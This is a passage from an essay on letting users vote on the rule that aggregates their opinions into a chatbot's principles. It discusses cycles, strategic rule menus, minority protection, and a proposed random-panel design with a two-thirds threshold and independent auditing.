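There are other obstacles to getting people's consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports what participants in a study thought would make an AI-assisted group decision legitimate. They wanted to see who voted and how, to know why a proposal passed or failed, and to have a vetted process with the option to vote again. Some of those who couldn't see how the system reached its result called it a black box or suspected it was rigged.

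A designer could provide all of this without letting anyone vote on the rule. The option to vote again comes closest to a meta-vote, but a group can vote again on a proposal under the same rule. So the study supports openness more clearly than it supports a population meta-vote.

There doesn't seem to be a published study in which a population votes on the aggregation rule for an AI system, either for real use or as an experiment. A company or an online community may have held such a vote without publishing it as research. Du's experiment comes close because users could choose the rule themselves, but a single user decided for both people. If the two users in the example had voted, the first would have voted for the rule that leads to D and the second for the rule that leads to C, and the vote would have tied.

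### What a meta-vote would settle

Without real cases, predictions about such a vote have to come from the general theory. It suggests that if users know which behaviour each rule would produce, they can end up repeating their disagreement about the behaviour in the meta-vote.

If the 100 raters care only about how the chatbot answers the question about abortion, the result depends on which rules the company offers them.

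| Rules on the menu | Result of the meta-vote | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality and runoff | Runoff wins 60–40 | Argues for one side |
| Plurality and Borda | Borda wins 60–40 | Summarizes both sides |
| Runoff and Borda | Borda wins 65–35 | Summarizes both sides |
| All three | Each rule picks itself | Depends on who counts the votes, and how |

A company that wanted its chatbot to argue for one side could leave Borda off the list of available rules and then hold an honest vote. It might not have to mislead anyone, since it could explain that its engineers found Borda harder to use.

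A vote on every pair of rules would at least avoid the deadlock, because Borda beats both of the others. But this works only when the majorities don't form a cycle. If they do, and each winner faces the next rule in turn, the company can get any of the three rules chosen by putting that rule last.

A meta-vote may also fail to protect minorities. In the group of 60 and 40, the Schulze method leads to option a and veto by consumption leads to option b, so the 60 would vote for Schulze and win. Schulze would still win if the meta-vote were counted by the veto standard, which lets the 60 block a rule if they prefer more than 40% of the menu to it. With only two rules on the menu, they prefer half of it to veto by consumption, so they can block that rule. The 40 can't block Schulze because they would need to prefer more than 60% of the menu to it.

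If someone adds a third rule that leads to c, the veto standard selects veto by consumption instead. Nobody prefers the third rule over veto by consumption, but adding it changes the winner. The 40 would therefore have a good reason to propose a rule they don't want.

These predictions assume that users care only about the chatbot's behaviour. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, argue that people care about how a group makes a decision as well as what it decides. They distinguish requirements on the procedure, such as being hard to manipulate, from requirements on the outcome, and allow for mixtures of the two. In one of their examples, someone wants to choose a conference's best paper by plurality, but doesn't mind which rule is used if her own paper wins.

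A few principled voters could end the deadlock among the 100 raters. Suppose that 11 of the 40 who want the chatbot to decline think it unfair to count only first choices, so they rank Borda first, plurality second and runoff still last. Borda then has 36 first places, runoff 35 and plurality 29. Borda now wins under all three rules, beating runoff by 65 to 35 in the runoff, although 40 people still want the chatbot to decline. Nobody knows how many users would vote this way.

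### Rules for questions nobody has asked yet

A chatbot answers millions of questions, and users can't predict how each aggregation rule would treat all of them. Barbera and Jackson's theory of thresholds fits this situation better than Koray's model, because voters in their theory know only how likely they are to favour a change. The theory covers only yes-or-no proposals, so it suits a vote on whether to add a principle to a chatbot's constitution better than a choice among several possible answers.

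Uncertainty can make users agree on a rule, but only if they don't expect to be on the same side every time. Suppose 100 users split 60 to 40 on every question. They can follow the majority, or follow one user drawn at random for each question.

| | Follow the majority | Follow a random user |
|---|---|---|
| The sides change at random: everyone's chance of getting her way | 60% | 52% |
| The sides stay the same: each of the 60 | 100% | 60% |
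| The sides stay the same: each of the 40 | 0% | 40% |

If the sides in a group of 100 people change at random from one question to the next, everyone prefers majority rule. If the same 60 people agree on every question, they still prefer majority rule and can outvote the other 40. Majority rule wins the vote on which rule to use in both cases, but everyone consents to it only in the first.

*The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) raises the worry that a fixed rule that an AI system applies repeatedly may keep overriding the same people. A rule that looks fair on any single question can therefore be unfair over a year of use. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI fell into two opinion groups, which hints at lasting divisions, although the team's method can split people into groups even when their differences are small.

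The best time to choose a rule is before users know which side they are on. It may be too late for that on familiar political questions, but perhaps not on newer ones, such as how much an AI assistant should do without asking its user.

### One possible design

Suppose a company wants its users to choose how it will turn their opinions into principles for a new assistant. It could set up the vote as follows.

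An independent body draws 1,001 adult users at random, and each gets one vote on the aggregation rule. The panel's majority will usually agree with the majority of all users, but if only 52% of users prefer one rule to another, the panel will choose the other about one time in ten. A company might want to screen out people who know nothing about AI, as Huang and colleagues did after their early trials produced poor data. That would improve the answers but exclude people the assistant may affect.

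The panel votes on a menu of aggregation rules. The company proposes Borda, Schulze and veto by consumption. Any other rule is added if 100 panel members ask for it, provided that it treats all users and all principles alike and an outside expert finds it workable. This stops the company from quietly leaving out a rule it dislikes. But members can also easily add rules for tactical reasons, so the votes must be counted by a method whose result is hard to change by adding rules.

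The panel sees how each rule would have decided a set of past disputes, so that its members understand what the rules do. Users and outside groups later supply the questions that the chosen rule will decide. The members can still guess which rule will suit them, but less reliably than if they knew those questions in advance.

In the first vote, the panel votes on every pair of rules, and a rule that beats all the others wins. If no rule does, the company draws lots among the rules that win the most pairs. Adding rules to the menu can't stop a rule that beats all the others from winning, unless one of the added rules beats it. If the company instead kept its existing rule whenever there was a cycle, it would benefit from creating cycles.

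The main weakness of this count, as in the group of 60 and 40, is that panel members who already know they belong to a lasting majority will reject veto by consumption. A company that considers minority protection essential would have to require it of every rule on the menu, and would therefore be deciding part of the question itself.

A newly drawn panel can later replace the rule, or change this voting requirement, by a two-thirds vote, which is 668 votes. If 60% of users want to drop a rule that protects the other 40%, a random panel has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching 668 votes. If 70% want to drop it, the chance is about 99%.

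A two-thirds requirement also makes a bad first choice of rule hard to replace. The company could review the rule after one year and let a simple majority change it, which would fit what participants in *AI and Collective Decisions* wanted. But by then users would know which rule had favoured them, so a lasting majority could use the review to remove the minority's protection. Keeping the two-thirds requirement seems safer if the company has tested the rules well; otherwise, a review seems better.

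A two-thirds majority isn't enough to protect equal votes here. If 70% of users pay for the assistant, a panel would almost always have the votes to count only paying users. The design therefore lets a panel extend the vote to more people but never take it away from anyone. This also prevents the company from selling extra votes, which could concentrate power without any change to the rule.

The company still makes most of the choices:

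| Choice | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which rule combines users' opinions | The panel |
| Which rules are on the menu | The company, the panel and an outside expert |
| Who can join the panel | The company at first; later panels can only add people |
| How to count the first meta-vote | The company |
| How many votes a later change needs | The company at first, then two thirds of a panel |
| Which past disputes the panel sees | The company, unless it hands this to someone else |
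| Which questions the rule decides | The company, from those that users and outside groups submit |
| How training turns the chosen principles into behaviour | The company |

The last two rows may matter most. Gafni's warning that ordinary powers can make a higher rule meaningless applies strongly here, since the company controls the model's data, training and release. It could respect the panel's rule in every vote but send the panel only trivial questions. Or it could adopt a principle and then train the model so that its answers barely change.

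Publishing the votes and the code, as Huang and colleagues did with their anonymized data, would let outsiders check the count. Checking the training is harder, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of how closely their model followed its constitution. An auditor could compare the model's answers with the winning principles, but the company would have to act on the findings only if a contract or a law required it.

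The company could also ask the panel to accept or reject the whole design before using it. If nearly everyone accepted, the company could claim something close to the founding consent that Rousseau wanted, at least from the panel. If most refused, the company would still have to choose some way for the assistant to combine its users' opinions.
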